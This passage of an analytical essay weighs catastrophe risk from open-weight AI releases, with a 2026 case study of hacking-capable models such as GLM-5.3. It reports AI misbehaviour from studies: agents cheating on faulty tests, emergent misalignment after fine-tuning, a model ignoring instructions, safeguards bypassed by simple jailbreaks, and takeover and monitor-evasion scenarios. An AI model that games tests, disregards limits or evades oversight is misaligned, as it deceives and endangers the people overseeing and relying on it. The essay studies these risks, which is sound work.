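When p is small, the result depends almost entirely on K multiplied by p. A hundred derivatives that each fail 1% of the time are about as dangerous as 1,000 that each fail 0.1% of the time. So knowing the number of derivatives is of little use without some idea of how often they fail.

The formula makes several strong assumptions. It assumes that at least one derivative is critical, since otherwise the risk is zero rather than q. All critical derivatives have the same p, which covers every run of a derivative. A shared flaw is certain to cause a catastrophe once a critical derivative is running. A single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, and nobody stops it in time. Builders learn nothing from one another that would lower p. Apart from the shared flaw, the derivatives fail independently, which is probably the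 least realistic assumption.

How much of P comes from release depends on whether the developer ran a model above the threshold before publishing it. If the developer did, the world had already faced the 5% chance of a shared flaw, and release would add about 60 of the 65 percentage points, all of them from separate failures. If the model was just below the threshold, nobody had yet run a critical version of it, and release would add all 65.

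The developer's success is also evidence against the shared flaw. If such a flaw had a 50% chance of appearing during the developer's own use, then an uneventful period lowers q from 5% to about 2.6%. If it had a 90% chance, q falls to about 0.5%. But the developer's success is weak evidence against flaws that would almost never appear in its own use, such as misbehavior that occurs only in response to a trigger the developer never typed, or goals that the model hides while people are watching.

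### What little is known about q and p

Derivatives inherit many of their parent models' flaws. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. For Llama 3.1 70B and a larger Llama based on it that can also read images, the figure was 97%. Related models that agree this often when both are wrong probably share less visible flaws too, although mistakes in an exam are not fatal flaws.

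Attackers can exploit this inheritance. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites work by Tan and colleagues, who found that a malicious prompt tuned to trick one model works better on that model's fine-tuned descendants than a prompt tuned on an unrelated model does.

The best evidence on p comes from emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on narrow bad data. The size of this effect is disputed. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, to subtract whatever damage fine-tuning itself does. They repeated each training run with a different random seed. Only two of the 12 models became misaligned both times, and three more did once.

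In five of the seven runs that went wrong, stopping training early would have prevented the misalignment and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned. In one run, DeepSeek V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, and the misalignment appeared only after that. A careful builder can therefore lower p with little loss of learning, but a careless one won't look for the right moment to stop. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) also notes that organisations may reuse other people's fine-tunes without repeating the original safety training.

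The two models that became misaligned both times were DeepSeek V3.1, with 671 billion weights, and a Qwen model with 235 billion, while the small models mostly stayed aligned. This is less reassuring, because models near the critical threshold will presumably be large. Domingues and colleagues found no clear link with size. They describe emergent misalignment as robust across model families and scales, and say that its cause remains contested. The two studies differ on which models are vulnerable, but both found that some large open models are.

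The experiments show that modifying a model can introduce bad behaviour the developer never saw. They don't give a value for p, because they don't measure how often such behaviour would be fatal in a much more capable system. After training on insecure code, for example, one model wrote about threatening a friend with a gun, which is not an attempt to take over anything.

### Do derivatives fail separately?

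Engineers have tested the assumption of independence before. In the 1980s, some hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write the same program and using the majority answer. If the versions failed independently, adding more would make a majority failure exponentially less likely. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), their versions failed together significantly more often than independence would predict, partly because programmers with similar training tend to misread things in the same way.

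AI models behave the same way. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) summarises a repeat of the experiment with 48 versions written by coding agents, which again failed together. It also reports a study of 12 models on 224 programming problems, in which a vote among five models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. Models from different companies are less diverse than they look. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers or model families may overstate a group's diversity.

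The strongest correlations are between copies of one model. In an experiment by Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, ten copies of a small Llama model bet on the answers to questions. Their errors had a correlation of ρ = 0.70. The researchers estimate how many independent forecasters N such agents are worth as

N_eff = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

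This is about 1.4 for both ten agents and a thousand. Most of the correlation came from a late stage of training in which a model learns to give the answers people prefer. Derivatives usually start from models that have already been through it.

Begin and colleagues' figure of 1.4 should not replace K in the risk formula, because it describes how much a crowd gains from averaging its guesses, whereas the formula gives the chance that at least one member fails. Correlation affects that chance too, and usually lowers it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model family is fragile, so that each derivative fails 1% of the time, and a 90% chance that it is sound and derivatives never fail on their own. The average p is still 0.1%. With 1,000 critical derivatives, a fragile family is almost certain to produce a failure, so the total risk is about 10%, compared with 63% if the failures were independent.

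That makes a failure less likely but larger, because a fragile family would produce about ten failures rather than one. Some catastrophes might require several failures. Carlsmith describes a situation in which no single AI system could take over, but people would lose control if many systems sought power within a short time, even without coordinating. A war, a natural disaster, or seeing one system seek power could prompt them all at once. Runs that are each below the critical threshold might then be critical together. Similar models would also be poor at monitoring one another, since they would tend to miss the same things.

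Contact between systems breaks independence in a worse way because it raises p itself. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, built networks of 256 agents and gave them programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, although all the agents ran the same model with fixed weights.

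The effect had limits. On the next problem every agent followed the rule, and in Vaid's smaller experiments one model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated. Cheating on a test is also far less serious than a catastrophe. But agents built on open weights will read the same code repositories and sometimes talk to one another, so a failure in one could make failures in others more likely.

### When society can wait for a warning

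In his August 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that people who worry about AI should use their limited political influence only on dangers where waiting for the first small disaster would be too late. His reason is that the public hates making sacrifices to prevent a disaster but reacts strongly, perhaps too strongly, once a small one has happened.

An AI takeover passes this test. A superintelligent system would hide its intentions until it expected to win, and the research needed to prevent that could take years. Criminal hacking with open models fails it. Alexander expects billions of dollars in damage, lawsuits against companies with poor security, and then a panic in which governments ban open weights. He finds it implausible that they would do nothing until the internet collapsed. He is therefore neutral about open weights for now, but doubts they can last.

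His argument has a weakness specific to open weights, which is that a ban after the first disaster comes too late for models already released. Waiting is safe only if those models can't cause a catastrophe, even with everything people might later add to them. This is plausible for hacking, because defenders can fix software while the attackers' old models stay the same. It is less plausible for dangers that people can't defend against quickly.

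Alexander isn't very worried about a takeover by an open model, even though takeover passes his test. He expects the six-month lead of closed models to give them time to warn people and prepare defences. The lead protects people only if the closed models are trustworthy, and he says himself that nobody currently knows how to align AI.

### Does biology give a warning?

Mass-casualty biological attacks are the hardest case for this test because a person would cause the harm, as with hacking, but one success might be irreversible, as with an AI takeover.

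Alexander expects warnings before AI makes bioterrorism catastrophic. Most bioterrorists are incompetent, and the median number of deaths in the attacks by non-state groups that Wikipedia lists is zero. Many of the best-known agents, such as anthrax and ricin, don't spread from person to person. He also argues that AI will make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. An anthrax mailing that would have killed one person would then kill two, and governments would panic. He grants that there might be no attempted attacks between those two stages, but thinks it more likely that AI will make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking will have alarmed governments by then anyway.

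The chance of getting a warning depends heavily on how often people attempt AI-assisted attacks. Suppose that AI takes six months to go from doubling the effect of an attack to multiplying it by a thousand, and that attempts happen at random times. If there is an average of one attempt a year, the chance of no attempt during those six months is about 61%. At four a year, it is about 14%. Even when there is an attempt, a failed or minor attack serves as a warning only if it comes to light and investigators work out that AI helped.

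The median attack is also the wrong guide to this danger, which comes from the rare competent attacker. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) cites an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology needed to create new pathogens. It argues that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of such people. If one in a million of them tried in a given year, there would be an attempt about every 33 years. If AI raised their number to 3 million and the newcomers were just as likely to try, there would be three attempts a year. The newcomers might well be more likely to try, since years of scientific training may deter reckless people.

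It is not clear how many people want such a weapon and lack only the knowledge. Dickson's post *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”...* (2025) complains that scenarios of very fast AI progress, such as the widely read *AI 2027*, ignore open models. When Dickson raised the risk of such weapons in an exchange under the post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said that few groups are interested in building super-viruses. He said he would become much more concerned if somebody showed him ten groups that would love to build one but were held back by a lack of expertise. Groups with the motive have existed. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which wanted to bring about the end of the world and killed 13 people with a nerve agent on the Tokyo underground in 1995.

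A warning is useful only if people can act on it in time. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its discovery. Nobody can repair human bodies the way a company repairs software. So it makes sense to separate biological agents that spread by themselves from those that don't. Toxins and anthrax are closer to criminal hacking, because an attack harms the people it reaches and then stops. An engineered contagious virus is closer to a takeover, because the first successful attack could be the catastrophe, so preventing one shouldn't be left to the normal course of politics.

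For this kind of misuse, release raises the risk even if it only lets more people make an attempt. K is roughly the number of people who could carry out such an attack with the model's help, and p is the chance that any given one of them tries and succeeds, so giving more people the means increases K. For a takeover, a thousand people running the same unmodified model may add little risk, and the risk depends instead on how many of them change the model in ways that could make it fail.

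### Objections to the multiplication view

Most derivatives are trivial, and critics are right that the tens of thousands of files in a model family are a poor measure of danger. If the parent is just below the threshold, this lowers K, since a reformatted copy or a small adapter for puzzles will never cross it. If the parent is above the threshold, even a trivial copy is critical, but p is lower because a model that behaves almost exactly like its parent has little new that could go wrong. In both cases the product of K and p is far smaller than the file count suggests. But the objection doesn't address the few teams that retrain large models, or users who want to cause harm, for whom an exact copy is good enough.

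A more ambitious objection is that an earlier system may block later ones. Whoever first has a very powerful and trustworthy AI could use it to stop dangerous projects, which would lower K directly, or to strengthen defences. Stronger defences would also lower K, because they raise the critical threshold, the capability at which a system's failure becomes irreversible.

Yudkowsky thinks survival requires something like this. He argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that restraint by the leaders only delays the danger, because weaker and weaker groups will become able to build dangerous AI. If somebody stopped Facebook's researchers, he writes, "some eager open-source collaborative" might destroy the world a year later. But he also thinks any system strong enough to stop such groups is itself extremely dangerous. In his view, building this protection would require at least one critical attempt, and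 a very hard one.

Kokotajlo expects blocking to happen in a very fast scenario. By the time a small laboratory published a model as good as the previous year's best, many superintelligent systems would already be working for governments. They would probably detect terrorists using the open model, and would know how to limit the damage from any they missed. He said he was not confident of this. Dickson replied that models frightening enough to drive the scenario's plot in early 2028 would be publicly available by early 2029. He added that a slowdown at the leading laboratories could make matters worse, since the world would wait longer for AI systems that could police misuse while people kept working with open models.

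Even if blocking works, it creates a new dependence. Carlsmith notes that if people need powerful AI agents to hold one agent in check, those agents may together have the power to take over, and safety then depends on their being unable or unwilling to coordinate. He would rather rely as much as possible on people, ordinary technology and AI systems that aren't agents. The objection is sound for a world that already has good defences, but it can't be assumed to hold in advance.

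Some people who take the risk of AI takeover seriously see wide release as protection. They expect that, among thousands of users, someone will soon try the worst prompts and the most reckless scaffolds. Any resulting harm would show what models of that strength can do while they are still too weak to do anything irreversible, which would give governments and companies a reason to act before the next generation arrives. A closed model may grow more capable without such rough testing, so the first bad prompt or safeguard failure could cause far more damage. On this view, open models are most useful when they follow the frontier closely, because a model that trails far behind reveals dangers too late to help.

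If this is right, early exposure lowers p for later models because builders learn which changes are dangerous, and it may lower q if outside researchers find a flaw that a whole model family shares. It doesn't change K unless governments respond by restricting releases. The evidence for this view is decent where failures are visible. Independent researchers discovered much of what is known about refusals and emergent misalignment by altering open models.

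The argument is much weaker for failures that appear only in strong systems. *AGI Ruin* points out that weak models may never deliberately deceive their developers, so years of public experience with them could be falsely reassuring. Early users can also miss behaviour that later methods would reveal, and finding a flaw doesn't correct the copies already in circulation. A developer could get some of the same benefit by giving many outside testers access to a closed model, though the testers would probably be less varied and less reckless than the public.

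The last common objection is that closed laboratories run many copies too. They serve millions of users, some of whom build their own scaffolds or pay to fine-tune the model, and their internal agents are often more capable than anything the public can use. According to the industry letter that Willison quotes, attackers can also breach closed models, and these models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. All of this is true, so keeping weights closed doesn't reduce the number of critical attempts to zero.

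The risk from closed systems doesn't lower K or p for the derivatives of an open model, but it does reduce how much risk a release can add. Suppose closed systems alone carried a 40% chance of catastrophe, and 1,000 open derivatives had an independent 63% chance of producing one. The total would be about 78%, so release would add 38 percentage points, instead of the 63 it would add if closed systems carried no risk. The copies a closed company runs are also mostly identical and under the same monitoring, so they are closer to one attempt repeated many times than to a thousand different attempts.

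## The first test: hacking-capable open models in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic judged its newest model too good at hacking for general release. Less than five months later a Chinese company, Z.ai, published the weights of a model with many of the same skills. Computer security became the first field in which people saw a seriously dangerous ability go from a restricted model to a downloadable one.

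### Why Anthropic held Mythos Preview back

To break into a system, an attacker needs a flaw in its software and an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something the owner doesn't want. AI models learned to find flaws before they learned to write exploits. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found flaws in one component of the Firefox browser, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. The model also found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, a system known for its security.

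The model gained this skill through general improvements in coding, reasoning and working autonomously, not because Anthropic trained it specifically to do this. Other developers could therefore expect to get it too as their models improved. Using the skill took little expertise. Engineers at Anthropic with no security training asked the model for a way to take over a remote machine, left it running overnight and found a complete exploit in the morning.

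*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic was most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to carry out the whole sequence, from a flaw to a finished attack. Epoch AI agreed in an outside review that the model was a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws. Early comparisons had partly hidden this jump because rival models were already close to the maximum score on the older tests.

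Anthropic therefore gave the model only to selected companies and open-source developers, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They compare it to fuzzers, programs that feed software random inputs to make it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers find flaws faster, as people had feared, but they are now a standard part of defence. The researchers were concerned about the period before defenders catch up, and Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start.

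Repairs are slow, though. Over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed when Anthropic announced it. Anthropic keeps the details of a flaw private for up to 135 days after reporting it, to give maintainers time to fix it. That period could last until 20 August for a flaw reported on 7 April, and until September or October for one reported in May.

### Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3

Open models improved quickly over the summer. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, and Kimi K3, the next strong open model, reached 32% in a joint assessment by the American and British institutes. NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, published the assessment. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

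Z.ai considered the model capable enough to need precautions. Axios reports that the company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and meanwhile gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. The journalists Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's own comparison of the model with Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model that only vetted organisations can use.

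| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws and confirming they are real) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (turning flaws into working attacks) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-building tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-building tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

By these figures, the open model had caught up at finding flaws but was still well behind at exploiting them, the skill that had made Anthropic hold back. GLM-5.3 completed fewer tasks in six hours than Mythos 5 did in two. With the extra four hours, GLM-5.3 completed 25 more tasks, while Mythos 5 completed 66 more. But Mythos 5 is a harder standard than the April model, and a lag was to be expected, since UK AISI had estimated that the best open model was 4 to 7 months behind on hacking.

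Z.ai's precautions were temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says the release lent credibility to both sides of the open-weights debate. On 17 August, while the weights were still private, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a warning about open models with such hacking skills.

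Two weeks gives partners enough time to find flaws, but repairs rarely reach users that quickly. Moonshot may also have delayed the release partly for reasons other than safety. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026), a podcast, Florian Brand observes that developers of open models increasingly keep a new model to themselves for a few weeks before releasing the weights. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October.

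Most of the defenders' head start came from Anthropic's decision in April. If Z.ai kept to its schedule, the weights came out around 28 August, 143 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Any flaw Anthropic reported after 15 April could still have been within its 135-day window then.

### What outside testers found

On 17 September CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. On 29 September Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, but that defenders can also benefit from the model.

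Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it competes with Z.ai, and its own policy of restricted access looks wiser if an unrestricted model is dangerous. CAISI belongs to a government that is trying to stay ahead of China in AI. But Japan's AI Safety Institute, which has less at stake, also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing attack code as its predecessor, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Z.ai's own scores show a similar increase, though the company had reason to exaggerate the model's skill.

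The comparison with Claude is less informative about closed models in general. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in the closed models Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (*Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). A universal jailbreak is a prompt that defeats a model's refusals on almost any subject.

NIST (2026) found the older GLM-5.2 potentially harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open models. GLM-5.3 may often need no jailbreak. The security company Irregular asked it to carry out 13 simulated attacks modelled on real incidents, and it refused none.

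In Irregular's test, GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once and never completed the other ten. In the successful runs, it moved between several machines, recovered when an approach failed and extracted the target data. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. The company had seen closed models make similar progress, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

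In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that the researchers examined. A model that has memorised the original code can spot what has changed, so such tests may overstate its ability to find previously unknown flaws. CyberGym, which also uses known flaws, could have a similar problem.

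The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular told it not to, and reached correct answers that way. This failure is minor in itself, but an agent that disregards instructions in this way might also ignore a limit on which machines it may attack. Irregular advises organisations to test how reliably the model follows restrictions before giving it more autonomy.

### The Firefox experiment

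The best evidence that GLM-5.3's skill is useful outside the usual tests comes from Epoch AI, which studied the patch gap, the time between the publication of a fix and its arrival on users' computers. Firefox is open source, so anyone can read a fix as soon as its programmers publish it. A fix can reveal the flaw it repairs, and users remain exposed until they receive the next version. Exploiting this gap used to take considerable time and expertise, or access to a restricted model.

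In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) set out to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. They gave GLM-5.3 an offline copy of Firefox and only the information that was public when each version came out, and let it work for up to 48 hours. For all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, it built a web page that could read files from the computer of anyone who opened it. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each version cost about $1,000 in computing.

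Memorisation can't explain these results, because the fixes appeared after Z.ai had published the weights. No provider's safeguards, including Z.ai's, stopped the work. The researchers told the model the task was a security exercise, but say their actions otherwise looked the same as a real attacker's.

The $1,000 excludes setup costs. Epoch spent more than $100,000 in total on its Firefox research, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment. At one new version a week, an attacker who had to repeat all that would pay roughly $150,000 to cover the first year. An attacker who got the finished setup from someone else would pay about $52,000 a year, or $1,000 for a single version.

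The speed of developing an exploit matters as much as its cost. Firefox now ships an update every week. If an attacker starts on the day of one update and the fix arrives in the next, an exploit that takes two days to develop leaves the attacker five days to use it, while one that takes 12 hours leaves six and a half. Ament and colleagues recommend delivering fixes faster and keeping them private until they are ready to ship.

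Six successes out of six is a strong result, but it probably overstates how easy the next version would be to attack. If the attacks had been independent, a method that worked on only 60% of versions would have succeeded six times in a row less than 5% of the time. They were not independent, because all the attacks on the most recent versions also relied on one further flaw that nobody had published. The researchers reported this flaw to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, which repaired it in the release of 27 October. The researchers expect the repair to make later attacks harder.

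Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed, although Epoch spent around $100,000 on computing there too. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed. They mention Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published five days later. They also decline to say whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall. Their experiment couldn't settle that, because it measured what one attacker can do, not how much the same model would help people repair Firefox.

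### The forecasts and Black October

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said that it "would be an actual disaster" if criminals got a similar model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected chaos in that case, with attackers able to exploit unknown flaws in nearly all software. Anthropic wrote that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Nathan Lambert disagreed with the general alarm but granted that this danger was far more tangible than earlier ones, such as GPT-4 helping people make biological weapons.

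In early October, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert argued that the alarming forecasts had probably been wrong. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos by all measures, and that there was little public evidence that much had changed. He claimed that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if the weights of Mythos itself had escaped in April. He expected more incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk. He also said that the people warning about open models had in effect made a prediction that could now be checked against events.

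The test's results soon became harder to interpret. In October, developers disclosed a series of critical flaws, including PHP2Shell and another in GitLab, a service where programmers store and share code. Reports of hacks also increased, and people began to call the month "Black October". At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals amid suspicions that hackers had stolen billions. The Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to break-ins were under strain.

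On 30 October Lambert reconsidered his argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He largely stood by it, but said he was nervous about it and was not a security expert. He withdrew the word "fine", at least for readers who had not expected a turbulent period, and gave more credit to people who had soberly predicted instability. He now expected the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works with software. He noted that the chaos had so far been confined to organisations running large digital products, and he doubted that cryptocurrency thefts were strong evidence, since that industry has always had them.

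The evidence justifies little more than this modest revision. Early October was too soon to declare the forecasts wrong, because criminals need time to adopt a new tool and investigators need time to find out what happened. The flaws disclosed in October are poor evidence of attacks, since defenders were also using AI to look for flaws. If each report stayed private for 135 days, the private period for flaws that Anthropic reported between 19 May and 18 June would have ended in October. Some of the flaws disclosed that month may therefore have been found by defenders. The hacks are better evidence of harm, but attackers could have carried them out with closed models or without any model.

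### Were open models involved?

Lambert lists the October incidents as signs that the hacking risks of AI were starting to materialise, but does not tie any of them to a particular model. It is still unclear whether GLM-5.3 or another open model contributed.

The question may stay open even if investigators look hard. They can examine what an intruder left on the victim's machines, but this rarely shows which model wrote a piece of code. A closed provider has records of what its customers asked for. *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, by the security researcher Joshua Saxe, cites two cases that Anthropic documented, one of them the first espionage campaign run largely by AI. Nobody has equivalent records for a model running on a criminal's own hardware.

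Public cases will therefore make closed models look more dangerous relative to open ones than they are. Suppose criminals use each kind of model in 100 attacks, and the public learns which model was used in 30% of the attacks with closed models and 2% of those with open ones. The public record would then show 30 attacks with closed models and two with open ones. A year without a confirmed attack using an open model would be weak evidence that none had occurred.

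The evidence is clearer that uncensored models were becoming easier to get. In their October podcast, Lambert and Brand discussed companies that had begun to sell access to models with refusals removed, including a version of DeepSeek. A year earlier, commercial hosts had rarely offered such models. But many customers may have legitimate reasons to want one, and the fact that companies offer these models doesn't show that anyone has used one in an attack.

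### Open models on the defenders' side

The AI intrusion with the clearest origin in 2026 was the break-in to Hugging Face's network, which the company disclosed in July. The attacker was not an open model but a system of OpenAI models still under evaluation. This was one of a series of attacks that summer by frontier models still in development, none of which required public weights. In *Lessons from the hacks*, Lambert (2026) blames the attacks partly on the pressure on companies to keep growing.

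Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open model, when closed models refused to analyse the attack. Data from a real attack contains malicious commands and code, so a model trained to refuse hacking requests may refuse the victim too. Running a model privately also keeps the victim's passwords and customer records from going to another company.

The Next Web quotes Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, as saying that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, calls this overstated. One successful investigation shows that an open model was useful when closed ones had failed, but not that open models prevent more attacks than they enable.

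The episode is also partly an argument for better access to closed models. A company that had registered in advance for a version without the usual refusals might not have needed GLM-5.2. But registration is easier for a well-known company than for a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that without open models, these capabilities would be concentrated in a few well-resourced organisations, while attackers would obtain them anyway. It recommends restricting the kinds of action agents can take and requiring a person's approval for some steps.

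In June, before GLM-5.3 existed, Lawfare, a website on law and national security, told governments to prepare for a world in which everybody has a model as strong as Mythos 5 on their desk. It called trying to keep such models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommended tightening the security of government and private systems instead. The events of that summer partly support this view. Anthropic's restrictions on its own model did not stop a similar one from becoming public, but they did give defenders 143 days, and defenders found thousands of flaws in that time.

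### Many more attempts, but recoverable ones

Three of the four premises behind the multiplication claim held up well in this case. Nobody can withdraw GLM-5.3, people altered it within weeks, and its safeguards hardly hindered anyone. The release also made it possible for more people to attempt a sophisticated attack. In April, that took rare expertise or a partnership with Anthropic. By October, about $1,000 of computing was enough once somebody had done the preparation. The size of the increase is uncertain because nobody knows how many people have used the model this way.

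Harm doesn't rise in proportion to the number of attempts. Lambert points out that an exploit for Firefox is only one step, because the attacker still has to get people to visit the malicious page. Criminals also have to turn stolen files into money without getting caught. Saxe thinks open agents will transform cybercrime because they can help with many of these tasks at once, with one person managing a team of hacking agents.

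The disagreement greatly affects estimates of how many attacks AI makes possible. Suppose that a gang divides its time equally between writing exploits, reaching victims and collecting the money. If AI eliminates the time spent writing exploits but doesn't speed up the other tasks, the gang can carry out 1.5 times as many attacks. If AI cuts the time for all three tasks by 90%, the gang can carry out ten times as many. Epoch tested only exploit writing. Irregular's scenarios cover more of an attack, and GLM-5.3 failed most of them.

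The fourth premise, that some of what people build will be capable enough for a critical attempt, went untested. People can change a stolen password, and they kept using Firefox while Mozilla repaired the flaw that Epoch had reported. The October hacks were costly but left everyone able to respond, though enough of them could overwhelm the people who do the repairs. GLM-5.3 is far less capable than the system in Yudkowsky's example, which hacks its way to building something smarter than itself.

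The survival of the internet is therefore not evidence against the multiplication view. If the model was below the critical threshold, K was zero, and both sides should have expected more misuse and no catastrophe. For the same reason, a much worse October would have shown that recoverable harms can be very expensive, but not that release multiplies critical attempts.

The timing in this case is a better guide to what would happen with more dangerous abilities than the amount of damage is. One developer recognised a danger and kept its model closed, and another published a comparable model 143 days later. Software makers could use that time to repair flaws, and they can continue now that it is over. If an ability to design pandemic viruses spread at the same pace, 143 days would be far too short to develop a defence, which Amodei expects to take years at best.

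## Ways to lower the number of dangerous downstream attempts

If 143 days is too short to prepare for an engineered virus, it would help if published models contained too little virology to be useful to an attacker. Developers can try to achieve this by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. They have the most options before training ends, fewer before release, and hardly any once the weights are public.

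### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough public test of filtering training data. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text per model, and varied how much biology they left out. They compiled a list of telltale terms from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats, then used software to flag every training document that contained at least two of those terms. The stricter filter removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version passed the flagged documents from the final stage to a small AI classifier, which let about half of them back in. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

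The researchers tested the models on harmless related subjects, such as the use of viruses as research tools, to avoid handling dangerous information. A model can score 46% on multiple-choice questions of this kind by always picking the longest of the four answers, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did about as well as chance on that version. Their scores on general knowledge and common-sense reasoning did not noticeably fall.

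The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. The models showed substantial resistance throughout the roughly 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had lasted less than a tenth as long. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge, so a downstream developer is unlikely to undo the filtering by accident.

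An attacker could afford far more than 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, since that many took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, or roughly $100 at $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting good data to be the main obstacle. The documents and test questions they borrowed had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect. The people best able to collect it are experts, who need the model's help least. But only one team has to succeed, because it can publish the fine-tuned model for everyone else.

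A filtered model can also use what it reads. When the researchers gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. A filtered model acting as an agent with a search tool could therefore fill some of the gaps in its knowledge, although a person could use the same tool without the model. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own field better than novices do. The same may be true of AI models, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test on large ones.

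The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small and weak, and it is unclear how well data filtering works on large models, which learn more from each document. OpenAI's filtering for gpt-oss removed only about half of the biology material and seems to have achieved little. Filtering is also harder to apply to hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

Filtering offers little protection against a misaligned system. Other researchers have removed toxic text from training data, and their models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn from only a few documents, but not for general tendencies, which presumably include seeking power. A misaligned model that knew no virology would lack one means of killing people, at least until it looked the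 subject up, but it would still be misaligned.

### Training that resists tampering

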